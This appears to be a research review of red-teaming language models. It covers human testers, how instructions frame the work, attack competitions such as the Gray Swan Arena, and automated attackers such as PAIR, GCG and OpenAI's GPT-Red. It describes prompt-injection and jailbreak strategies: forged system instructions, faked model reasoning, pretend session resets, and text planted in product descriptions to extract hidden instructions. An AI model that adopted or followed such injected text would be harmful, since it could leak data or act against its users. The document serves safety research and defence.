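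The raters judged nearly half of the submitted prompts unsafe as text, and an automatic filter missed about two thirds of those. Only about 31% of the submissions combined a safe prompt with an unsafe picture, according to the raters' votes. That is still some 470 failures that a text-only check should not be expected to catch.

Quaye and colleagues think people are especially good at this kind of search. They may be right, but they didn't run an automated attacker on the same task. A program could work through a long list of red liquids, but it would be less likely to try religious food rules unless someone had told it that a picture could be offensive without showing blood or nudity.

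### Testers' backgrounds

The STAR researchers ran one of the few experiments on whether a tester's background matters. They assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to other people. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and others in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the instructions named both the rule and the group, so members could use their experience only to choose a strategy and wording. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have looked for different harms without those instructions.

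Background made more difference to how people judged conversations. In the paper's tables, members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 38% or 39% for other people (the paper's text gives 30%, which the tables don't support). The difference was clear for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Members objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other people objected more often when the model didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

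Adversarial Nibbler produced a much larger disagreement. Participants marked 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three of a picture's five raters chose that label for only three pictures. By contrast, participants marked 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and a majority of raters did so for 769. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less varied than the participants. Some participants may also have stretched the category to score points. A developer who counted only majority votes would have discarded nearly all the participants' reports of stereotypes.

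A Korean study shows more directly what personal experience can contribute. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), the testers were people affected by prejudice against *jibangdae*, universities outside the capital region. They received attack templates and a card suggesting six kinds of strategy, and filled these in with discrimination they had experienced. One tester, a private tutor, had learned from older students that parents in some areas only want tutors from prestigious universities, and built an attack around that. Another used role play in five of eight attacks, with roles such as a job interviewer and a partner on a blind date. Role play is an old strategy, but the testers knew where in Korean life the prejudice does damage. A program could write the tutoring attack once someone had described the tutoring market to it.

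Geography matters for the same reason. Quaye and colleagues estimated from website visits that more than half of their participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. *Going PLACES* (2026) used a similar interface with 524 people in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, who submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures. Their prompts mentioned, for example, a Ghanaian spirit, a theatre tradition from Karnataka and a Buddhist monument in Bihar. Few testers in California would think to ask for these or notice if the picture was wrong.

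### Changing only the instructions

These exercises differed in so many ways that it is hard to say how much the instructions mattered. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the instructions. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated.

The instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the expertise required, the incentives, the system under attack, the tester's role, the rules of conduct, the method of judging success, the report format, the limits on time or attempts, and whether testers work at the same time. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits for people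 ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Instructions for people often prohibit certain actions, whereas those for automated attackers often state that no ethical limits apply.

The researchers took five sets of instructions written for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022, the ones from the Korean study, and one from a British government contest. A language model rewrote each set for three harms (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version mentioned only physical harm, the narrower one specified loss of life, and the narrowest also included a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

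A small language model, rather than human testers, wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 sets and refined them using the automated attacker PAIR. The researchers sent these to five freely downloadable models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable responses, which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
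| --- | --- | --- |
| Detail about the harm | Broad | 18.3% |
| | Narrower | 16.1% |
| | Narrowest | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples | With | 21.7% |
| | Without | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With | 15.1% |
| | Without | 18.7% |

The averages for detail combine two different patterns. As the instructions became narrower, the success rate for physical harm fell from 14.6% to 13.1% and then 12.5%, while the rate for psychological harm fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that narrow instructions help if they target something poorly guarded and hurt if the developer has guarded it well. Results for the largest target model fit this explanation. Attacks on it under broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% under either of the narrower versions.

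However, the narrower instructions sometimes changed the subject as well as the level of detail. The broad version of autonomy harm was about people losing control over their decisions, identity or work. The narrower version was about infringing copyright and other intellectual property, and the narrowest was about obtaining a long passage from a novel. So the drop from 19.2% to 15.3% in this category could be due simply to copyright attacks being harder.

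The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because the researchers only recorded which of the five original texts had them, rather than adding or removing them. Only Anthropic's and the British instructions contained examples, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% is a difference between two texts and three others that differed in many ways. Definitions have the same problem, since they appeared only in the British text and an old one from Meta. Length wasn't assigned at random either. When a stronger commercial model wrote the attacks, the differences for examples and definitions were in the same direction, but neither was statistically significant until the researchers dropped an adjustment for the original text.

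There is also reason to doubt that people would respond to instructions as this attacker did. Its first drafts included requests to explain climate change and to design a logo for a coffee shop, which a paid tester would be unlikely to submit as attacks. However, testers in the Korean study said that examples closer to their own subject would have helped more than the general templates they received. This fits the result for examples, but it is only their opinion. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with people, and they hope theirs will prompt such research.

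The researchers conclude that a red-teaming exercise's coverage is chosen when the exercise is designed. In their statistical model, a typical change in the harm named by the instructions multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, those changes would raise it to about 20% and 21%. The choice of harm may therefore affect the success rate nearly as much as the choice of target model. But the four properties in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded, and adding the harm, the original text and the target model brought this to about 10%. The remaining variation must come from other things, presumably including chance and the wording of each attack. A single judge scored every response, and a different judge might have produced different rates.

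The conclusion about coverage still seems right, but the best support for it comes from the human exercises. A success rate measures how often attacks worked, not which harms the testers thought of. The crowdworkers who never asked for harmful code and the STAR testers who found so much about race and gender suggest that testers mostly look for what their instructions direct them to. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the instructions alongside the results, or at least describe them. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a model with few reported failures was safe or the testers were looking for other problems.

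### Strain, and what testers will not probe

Testers also avoid some subjects because the work is unpleasant, and responsible organisers let them. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to choose only topics within their own tolerance for risk. This was a sensible protection, but it also gave them a reason to avoid subjects such as child abuse and self-harm, which were among the rarer topics in the collection. Nobody can say how much of that rarity this explains, since workers didn't record the topics they avoided. Quaye and colleagues also encouraged participants to set limits on the harms they would investigate. STAR assigned the rules but let testers opt out, and its instructions warned that testers might have to say offensive things themselves.

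Red teamers differ from content moderators, who read disturbing material that other people have made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red teamers play a part in a conversation and help create the material. Some also have to keep what they find confidential, which presumably makes it harder to talk about a bad day. A good tester needs what *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls an "antagonistic imagination". The paper compares red teamers to emergency workers and police investigators, who can develop lasting psychological symptoms from repeated exposure, but notes that there is little research on red teamers themselves.

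Ganguli and colleagues found little distress among the people who reviewed finished conversations, but the evidence is limited. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling afraid. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and the survey was optional, so the figures may leave out people who found the work distressing. The workers who wrote the attacks generally said they enjoyed the task. Neither group's work resembles that of a specialist who spends months on one disturbing subject.

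Automation can take over some of this work and spare people the distress of writing thousands of messages about self-harm. People still have to check the results, and Feffer and colleagues report reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing their automated attacks. Automated attackers can also refuse a subject. The model that wrote the attacks in their experiment did so when it was allowed to reason before answering, so the researchers switched the reasoning off.

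## What public attack competitions show

A competition usually specifies the exact result that counts, while a paid tester's instructions suggest what to look for. Entrants attack the organisers' scenarios through a web page, read the reply and try again. A judge scores the attacks, and the organisers then pay prizes for being first, fastest or most prolific. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such contests show how models will stand up to real adversaries, who adapt their attacks to each target. A fixed list of known attacks can't show this, and newer models increasingly resist such attacks.

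### The early contests

HackAPrompt, held in 2023, drew more than 2,800 people, who submitted about 600,000 prompts. Entrants had to make a model print an exact phrase and nothing else, but the model often added more text after it. Some entrants solved this by padding their prompts with so much filler that the model had room left only for the phrase, an attack the organisers hadn't anticipated.

In Tensor Trust, an online game from the same year, each player wrote instructions for a model to protect a pretend bank account, and other players tried to get in by sending the model messages. Players made more than 560,000 attacks. One player discovered that the model became much easier to confuse when given a rare fragment of text that had probably hardly appeared in its training data.

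At DEF CON that August, about 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, working through set challenges. The organisers concluded that successful attacks were often hard to tell from ordinary use. For instance, people who included a mistaken belief in a question could unintentionally get the model to repeat it as fact.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run most of the large contests since then on a platform called the Arena. The first took place in September and October 2024, with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan counted 631 participants and 100,000 attempts against 25 models.

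### The 2025 agent challenge

The company's next big contest ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, with new scenarios added each week. Each model played an agent with a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. One was a medical clerk that was allowed to look up only the current user's records, and entrants had to get it to reveal someone else's. Another sold insulin, which by law could cost at most $35 a vial, and entrants had to make it charge $350. They also had to get a finance assistant to argue that cereal is a soup, which was harmless but broke a rule against going off topic.

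Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sponsored the contest, reviewed appeals.

Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people shared $171,800 in prizes. There were about 62,000 successful attacks, so the prize money came to roughly $2.80 per attack. That figure is low because most entrants won nothing, and it excludes the cost of running the models and judging the results.

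The contest had 968 combinations of model and scenario. The top five entrants each broke 924 of them, so the organisers ranked them by speed. Their identical scores suggest that they had reached a ceiling, perhaps because some combinations were unavailable or opened too late. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of which of the five was the most skilful attacker.

Speed also affected how people worked. One of the five, Wyatt Walls, called the competition "a race" and said his prompts weren't best practice, only good enough to fool a leading model. An entrant in a hurry has good reason to reuse an attack that works rather than look for another. Organisers can reward qualities other than speed. For a small contest at the 2025 DEF CON, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges. That contest was too small to show whether such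 prizes produce more varied attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes three common strategies. Entrants wrote fake system instructions, supplied fake reasoning in which the model seemed to have already approved the request, or pretended that a new session had begun under different rules. Variants of the fake system instructions worked on every model and in every scenario. Some attacks needed hardly any changes between scenarios. One template, which only required swapping in a new harmful task, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, and in 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3.

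The researchers also selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that weren't in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in close to 100%.

### Hours of rewording and ten minutes of rethinking

Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article on the Arena's website, gives the best account of an entrant changing strategy. She interviewed a security engineer who competed as Clovis Mint and was one of five entrants who tied for first place. In one scenario, he had to plant text in a product description that would make a shopping assistant reveal its hidden instructions. He disguised the text as part of a software test that required the disclosure. This worked on every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he spent several hours rewording the text for that model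 without success.

Then he started again with a much smaller goal, to make the assistant call the user by a name he had picked at random. When it did, he knew the model had treated his planted text as a message from the user. He built the full attack on that mistake, and the new approach took ten minutes from scratch.

After a refusal he knew only that something was wrong, but the harmless test showed him which step worked. Choosing that test took judgement, though an automated attacker could be given the lesson he drew from it, which was to step back and try a new approach when stuck. The evidence is also a single success, recalled in an article meant to attract new entrants.

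The interview also shows that some competition attacks include text written by models. For the cereal scenario, Clovis Mint used a 4,225-word set of fake system instructions that he had asked Claude to write. Contest records are therefore likely to contain some model-written text, which makes them an imperfect measure of what people can do unaided.

He found indirect injections much harder than direct attacks. The contest's average success rate was higher for indirect attacks (27.1%) than for direct ones (5.7%), but that doesn't show that indirect attacks took less effort to write. Only 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, which is lower than both averages, so the averages can't be shares of all attempts. They probably count only attacks that entrants submitted for judging. If so, the higher rate could mean that entrants could easily tell when an indirect attack had worked, or that weaker attackers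 avoided those scenarios.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A later Gray Swan contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026, dealt only with indirect injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Entrants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded.

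Entrants had several advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation that led up to the injection, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers also asked developers to switch off separate filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. But an entrant could plant only one text per attempt and couldn't respond to what the agent did next.

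To make the comparison between models fairer, the organisers gave the models random names, different for each entrant, so that nobody could target a famous one. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers.

The requirement to hide the attack lowered success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%. It carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the check on its final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%. It carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, and about a quarter of those passed the same check. The 16% and 2% figures are more relevant to a company worried about the action itself, such as a deleted file or a leaked document.

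The choice of strategy, at least as the researchers labelled it, affected success less than the choice of model. Faking the model's own reasoning worked best, succeeding in 4.3% of attempts, and emotional manipulation worked worst, at 1.6%. Most of the other strategies succeeded in 3% to 4% of attempts. An average attempt combined about four strategies, so their effects are hard to separate, and a prolific entrant who always used the same strategy could shift its average. Still, a list of strategies ranked by success would be of limited help to a new attacker, and much must depend on how well the attacker fits the strategy to the scenario.

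Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so attackers could still succeed at the end. But the count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so the steady rise doesn't mean they kept finding new weaknesses.

### A few people did most of the work

The 50 most active entrants in this contest, about 11% of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with fewer than 80 for the others. Many people who sign up for these events barely take part. Bozdemir and Bertollo report in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* that only 217 of the 504 people who registered for a ten-day contest were active.

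The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If these were the same 50 people, they succeeded at about the same rate per attempt as everyone else, and had more successes mainly because they made more attempts. But they may have spent more of their attempts on difficult targets, which would hide greater skill.

Successes in the 2025 challenge were also concentrated among a few entrants. The top ten, about 0.5% of entrants, had 8,955 successes, counting each combination of model and scenario once. That was at least 14% of the total. Six of the seven highest earners on Gray Swan's list of overall contest winnings were also in the 2025 top ten. This might suggest lasting skill, but the winnings may include prizes from the 2025 challenge. If they do, Walls had won about $5,000 in other contests and Clovis Mint only about $220.

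The attacks that worked widely are better evidence of individual skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of almost identically worded attacks, and each group succeeded in at least three scenarios.

| What the template does | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Entrants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Imitates a formal document that cancels the usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
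| Uses lines and symbols to make new rules look urgent | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assigns the model a made-up ethical setting | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Begins with harmless material and then adds commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four people each supplied a whole family of attacks. This is partly because the method groups attacks by near-identical wording, which is likely to come from one person reusing a template. Someone else may have had the same idea but worded it differently.

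The simulation template, for example, belongs to a broader strategy of presenting the task as a game or a piece of fiction, which jailbreakers were already using in 2022. Entrants used that strategy in 9,263 attempts, of which 3.7% succeeded, close to the average. But one person wrote a version that worked in about half of the scenarios. If that person had not entered, the organisers might have got a noticeably better impression of the models, even with the other 463 entrants.

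### Why attacks on strong models transfer

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

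Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work only where the training is poor. This fits the results of the 2025 challenge, where attacks that worked on the more robust models also transferred best to other models.

However, some of this pattern would appear even if the models shared no weakness. An attack that beats the hardest target is likely to be strong in general. Opus also failed in only about a third of the scenarios, and those were probably easier to attack on any model. The attacks that beat Opus would then transfer well partly because they came from easier scenarios, whereas successful attacks on weaker models came from nearly all the scenarios. Comparing transfer only within the scenarios where Opus failed would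 help separate these explanations.

The sample is also small. Only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus, so the range of 44% to 81% means that about 19 to 36 of them worked on each of the other models. The researchers also ran each attack only once per target, and an attack doesn't always work twice on the same model.

A developer may learn more from a few dozen successful attacks on the best-defended model than from hundreds on a weak one. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the commercial models, and it shares the stronger ones with developers and government institutes. This is sensible, but it means outside researchers mostly see the attacks that transfer worst. Gray Swan also uses techniques from the Arena to train Shade, its automated attacker, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

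These contests compare people with one another, and none of the results so far show how a program would have done. Because the scenarios are fixed, researchers can test that later. OpenAI has replayed Arena scenarios with the automated attacker from its *GPT-Red* (2026), and *The Attacker Moves Second* ran a competition alongside automated attacks.

### Fewer people able to compete

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Fortune that the best attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In 2024 the targets were mostly chatbots, and someone good with words could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day.

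Fredrikson said that setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical knowledge, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community remains at its peak of about 15,000, but he said it would have shrunk without a lot of work by the company. He still thinks a student from a non-technical field could become competent without years of experience. He has a commercial interest in saying this because his company needs entrants, but the new Arena does offer beginners' challenges and training certificates.

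If he is right about the shrinking pool, future contests will depend even more on a few specialists. These specialists may be better at attacking agents, but they are less likely to include someone like the lawyer from Melbourne. The lack of such people matters more for noticing harms in areas such as legal or medical work than for finding technical weaknesses.

In October 2026 Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and new scenarios came out each week until November 2. The contest used agents as companies run them, and Fredrikson said models on the public Arena keep their guardrails. Success rates will therefore be hard to compare with those from the earlier contest, where the organisers asked for filters to be off. Reflection AI entered its Beam model and described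 the contest in its November report, but gave no results. Nobody else seems to have published any by early December.

### When entrants choose the flaw

The organisers of these Gray Swan contests chose the harms, so the results are good evidence about strategy and wording but almost no evidence of who is good at deciding what to look for. If an entrant had noticed that the insulin seller also gave dangerous advice about doses, the judge would have ignored it. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, entrants did not submit about three quarters of their attempts for judging, so nobody checked those attempts for other kinds of failure.

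At a DEF CON contest in August 2024, the target was OLMo, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter meant to block harmful requests. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers opened by telling a packed room of hackers that they would fail to find flaws in the system. The model came with a model card, a document that lists what a model can do and how often it fails. Entrants had to find a problem that the card didn't mention and show that it happened often enough to matter.

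The winner of the prize for best single submission described his approach in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He began with an ordinary jailbreak, switching languages and asking for the answer as a computer program. This got the model to explain a biological attack and earned him a first payment. On the second day the organisers added a higher tier for broader flaws, but he didn't understand what they wanted. After talking to one of them and reading about how to report flaws in AI, he decided to attack the claims on the model's card rather than its refusals.

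OLMo's model card said nothing about legal advice. One participant remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research, and he knew that language models often make things up. So he asked OLMo to agree with common legal misconceptions, and then to summarise laws that didn't exist. It invented details of a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", including a bill number. The judges wanted 20 prompts and he had eight, so he wrote 12 more by changing the imaginary documents. As a result, the organisers added a warning to the model card that the model might give professional advice by accident and couldn't replace a qualified professional.

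A program could have written those 12 variations, and perhaps all 20 prompts once someone had suggested fictitious laws. The human's contribution was to connect a known weakness of language models with a job in which it could do damage. He started, like most jailbreakers, with an obviously forbidden request, and made that connection only after the rules changed. The organisers also helped him, and he learned only later that the filter was supposed to block legal advice.

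This winner's account shows that a contest can reward the choice of harm if the organisers leave the goal open and are willing to judge whatever entrants submit. It is one person's account of his own success, though, and it doesn't establish how many other entrants found new harms or whether a model asked to read the card would also have thought of legal advice.

Judging open-ended reports takes much more work than checking whether an agent made a particular payment. The winner had to collect statistics on each prompt, and experts had to read his report and comment on it. The organisers also began requiring submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The winner's first attack had relied on both, and the contest no longer covered flaws that appeared only in those languages.

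## How automated attackers search and what they need from people

Automated attackers work much like contest entrants, except that a score replaces the entrant's reading of the reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most strong attacks share, including those by people. The attacker proposes one or more attacks, sends them to the target, scores the results and uses the scores to choose the next ones.

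Automated attackers differ mainly in what they change between rounds. They can swap single words, rewrite a whole prompt, combine old prompts into new ones or retrain the model that writes the prompts. They also differ in how much of the target model they can access. A developer can give an attack program access to the model's internal numbers, but an outsider usually sees only the replies unless the model is free to download.

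### Four ways to search

Gradient search works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Suppose a chatbot must never name the murderer in a detective novel. The attacker chooses how the reply should begin, for example "The murderer is", and adds a string of random tokens to the end of its request. It then measures how far the model is from giving that reply, using a number called the loss:

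loss = −[ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂) + … + ln p(tₙ)]

Here p(t₁) is the probability that the reply starts with the first target token, p(t₂) is the probability that the second token follows it, and so on. If the three words have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 3.22. If a change to the added string raises the first probability to 0.4, the loss drops to 1.83. At a loss of zero, the model would be certain to begin its reply with those three words.

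The gradient, which the program calculates from the model's internals, estimates which replacement tokens would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because a token can't change by a small amount, so the program tests a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and starts again. GCG, the standard version, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token string that usually looks like gibberish. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.

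A language model can instead rewrite failed prompts in ordinary language. In PAIR, an attacker model gets the goal, its last prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score, and writes a new version. A related method, TAP, tries several rewrites at each step and drops the least promising. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both succeeded on 60% of harmful requests against Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, but PAIR needed 26 model calls per request and TAP 762. The extra calls helped against GPT-4o, where TAP succeeded on 66% of requests and PAIR on 53%.

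OpenAI compared an attacker model that could read the results of its earlier attempts with the same model making independent attempts. With the same number of queries, the model that could read its results succeeded more often, especially when the number of queries was large.

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of attacks and makes new ones by changing or combining them. If it keeps only the highest-scoring attacks, the descendants of one good attack soon fill the collection. To prevent this, the designers set up a grid, labeling the rows with harm categories and the columns with strategies, and each cell holds the best attack so far for that combination. The program takes an attack from one cell, has a model adapt it to another cell and sends it to the target. If the judge rates the new attack above the one already in that cell, the new one replaces it. A self-harm prompt written in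 teenage slang can therefore stay in the collection with a success rate of 10%, even if a role-play prompt about fraud works 90% of the time, because they are in different cells.

Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, searches this way. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on only 18% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B, after about 6,000 model calls of preparation. But the tests measured success on a list of specific requests, so they are weak evidence of how well a grid covers many kinds of attack. The grid also depends on the people who draw it, because the method generates no attacks for a harm that they haven't given a row.

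Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The model writes a group of attacks on the same request and gets a reward for each. In one common method, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attack's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attacks succeed and earn 1, and two fail and earn 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The successes score +1 and the failures −1, and training makes the model more likely to write attacks like the successful ones. If all four fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing, so it is hard to start training against a well-defended target.

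Training an attacker is expensive, but the finished attacker is fast. The one trained in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes a multi-turn attack in 0.05 seconds, compared with 7.6 seconds for a method in which several models work together. This is partly because it writes all its messages before receiving any replies, so it couldn't have held the paper-clip conversation from the 2022 interviews.

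### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose an attacker model has four ways of getting the murderer's name and starts by using each for a quarter of its attempts. Role play works 60% of the time, a forged letter from the novelist 40%, a cipher 10% and gibberish never. Each round of training multiplies the share of each approach by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After five rounds, role play makes up 88% of attempts and the cipher about 0.01%. The forged letter makes up only 12%, although it still works 40% of the time.

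A bonus for novelty can change the ranking. The table shows each approach's average reward at that point if a success earns 1 and the bonus equals the share of recent attempts that used other approaches.

| Approach | Success rate | Share of attempts | Reward for success only | With a bonus for successful attacks | With a bonus for every attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role play | 60% | 88% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
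| Forged letter | 40% | 12% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Cipher | 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Gibberish | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If only successful attacks earned the bonus, the forged letter would earn more than role play at first. Its share would grow to 20%, when both would earn 0.72. The cipher would still disappear, because it can't earn more than 0.20. If every attack earned the bonus, even gibberish would earn more than role play, so the attacker would learn to be original whether or not its attacks worked.

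OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that failed. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 Turbo suggest specific goals, such as getting instructions for stealing a car, and trained a separate model to pursue them. They rewarded this model using a general safety filter, a rule for the particular goal and a bonus for differing from past attempts.

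Song and colleagues use one bonus to reward strategies that are rare in the current group of attacks and another to reward unusual content. A model identifies the strategy in each message from a fixed list. To measure how unusual an attack's content is, the researchers convert the attack into numbers that represent its meaning and compare them with those of other attacks. At first this mostly measured the topic. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, attacks on the same request averaged 0.65 even when their strategies differed, while attacks that shared only a strategy averaged 0.35. The researchers therefore removed the part of the numbers that identified the request.

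They also give the bonuses only to attacks that work well enough to pass a threshold, for the reason given in the last column of the table. In a small test on 30 harmful requests, their attacker succeeded on the first try 66.7% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.26. Lowering the threshold to zero raised diversity to 0.32 but reduced first-try success to 41.3%.

In a larger test, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as its strongest rival, for the same number of successful attacks. The extra variety was useful because the target models had different weaknesses. Successful attacks on GPT-5 mini relied most on fictional settings, while those on Claude Opus 4.6 relied most on asking for instructions step by step. However, the strategy bonus only covers strategies on the list.

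Another remedy is to change the training data. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) started with an attacker that succeeded 21.1% of the time and covered about 196 topics, counted in a sample of up to 1,000 successful attacks per harm category. Training it on its own successes raised the success rate to 56.2% but reduced the number of topics to 182. When they removed near-duplicates from a larger set of successes before training, the attacker succeeded 52.5% of the time and covered 346 topics. The added topics are worth the slightly lower success rate, although an attacker could cover 346 topics with a single strategy.

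### Self-play and GPT-Red

In self-play, an attacker and its targets train against each other. OpenAI used it to train GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned mainly to write prompt injections. Each round has four steps:

1. The training program picks a scenario, a defender model and a goal, such as making an agent send a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the email, web page or file where it must put its attack. It tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits one attack.
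3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the scenario's rules, and these earn nothing.
4. The defender carries on with the user's task, with the attack in place, and the program works out the rewards.

GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defenders earn theirs for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, because a defender rewarded only for resistance could do well by refusing to read any email.

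In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, so it had to probe each one first. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the others. Varying the targets can therefore keep attacks diverse without a formula for novelty.

GPT-Red's first attacks in training were blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. Later ones imitated the target's reasoning, so that the target mistook the attacker's plan for its own. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack, but entrants in the 2025 agent challenge had already given models fake reasoning that approved the request. GPT-Red may have reached the idea independently, or GPT-5.5 may have picked it up from published accounts.

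OpenAI's researchers built the scenarios from tasks they already used to train ordinary skills, such as web research, email and coding, and marked places where an attacker could insert text. They let GPT-Red change one tool's output, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the files that hold the user's standing instructions. They gave it goals such as leaking private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. Almost any new training task can become a scenario, so this method can produce a great many, but GPT-Red gets no reward for finding a harm outside its goals. It later beat human contestants on scenarios written by the contest organisers, but OpenAI notes that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not.

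### Attempts to remove the human contribution

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published jailbreak methods and concluded that most still depend heavily on human strategies and reuse fixed patterns. Several projects have tried to automate more of the work. AutoRedTeamer and Jailbreak-Zero generate their own test prompts. In *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 designs whole attack programs, which then write the prompts. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that invent new versions of gradient search. The table shows what people gave each system at the start.

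| Project | Goals | Judge | Access to the target | Starting strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Names of harm categories | A language model | Replies only | A library of attacks, plus research papers |
| Hu and colleagues | 14 written policies | A safety classifier | Replies only | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | A list of harmful requests | A classifier for harmful answers | Replies only | Two existing designs |
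| *Claudini* | A harmful request, or random text | The loss | Full | 33 published methods |

Models can now turn a harm category into specific test prompts quite well. Given only the words "hate speech", AutoRedTeamer divides the subject into parts such as coded language and the targeting of particular groups, places them in settings such as social media or a workplace, and writes a prompt for each. Zhou and colleagues found its prompts across 314 categories from a published taxonomy to be as diverse as those in collections compiled by people. Hu and colleagues trained their attacker on nine policies, and it also became more successful on policies outside the training set.

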